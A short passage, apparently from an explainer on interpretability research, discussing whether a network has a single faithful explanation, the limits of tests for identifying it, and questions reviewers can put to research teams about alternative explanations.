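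Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. They argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, and that a faithful explanation must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers. This requirement would eliminate many rival explanations. But even if a unique explanation exists, the available tests may not be enough to identify it. The two researchers in the example are in this position before they try a = 2. Barez and colleagues still list the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem in the field.

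A funder does not always need to know which of two explanations is correct. Either will do if they make the same predictions for every situation the model will meet, but a safety team may need to know which is right if their predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs. A reviewer can ask a research team to name the best alternative to its explanation, and a team that cannot has probably not looked for one. The reviewer can also ask for one experiment for which the two explanations predict different results.
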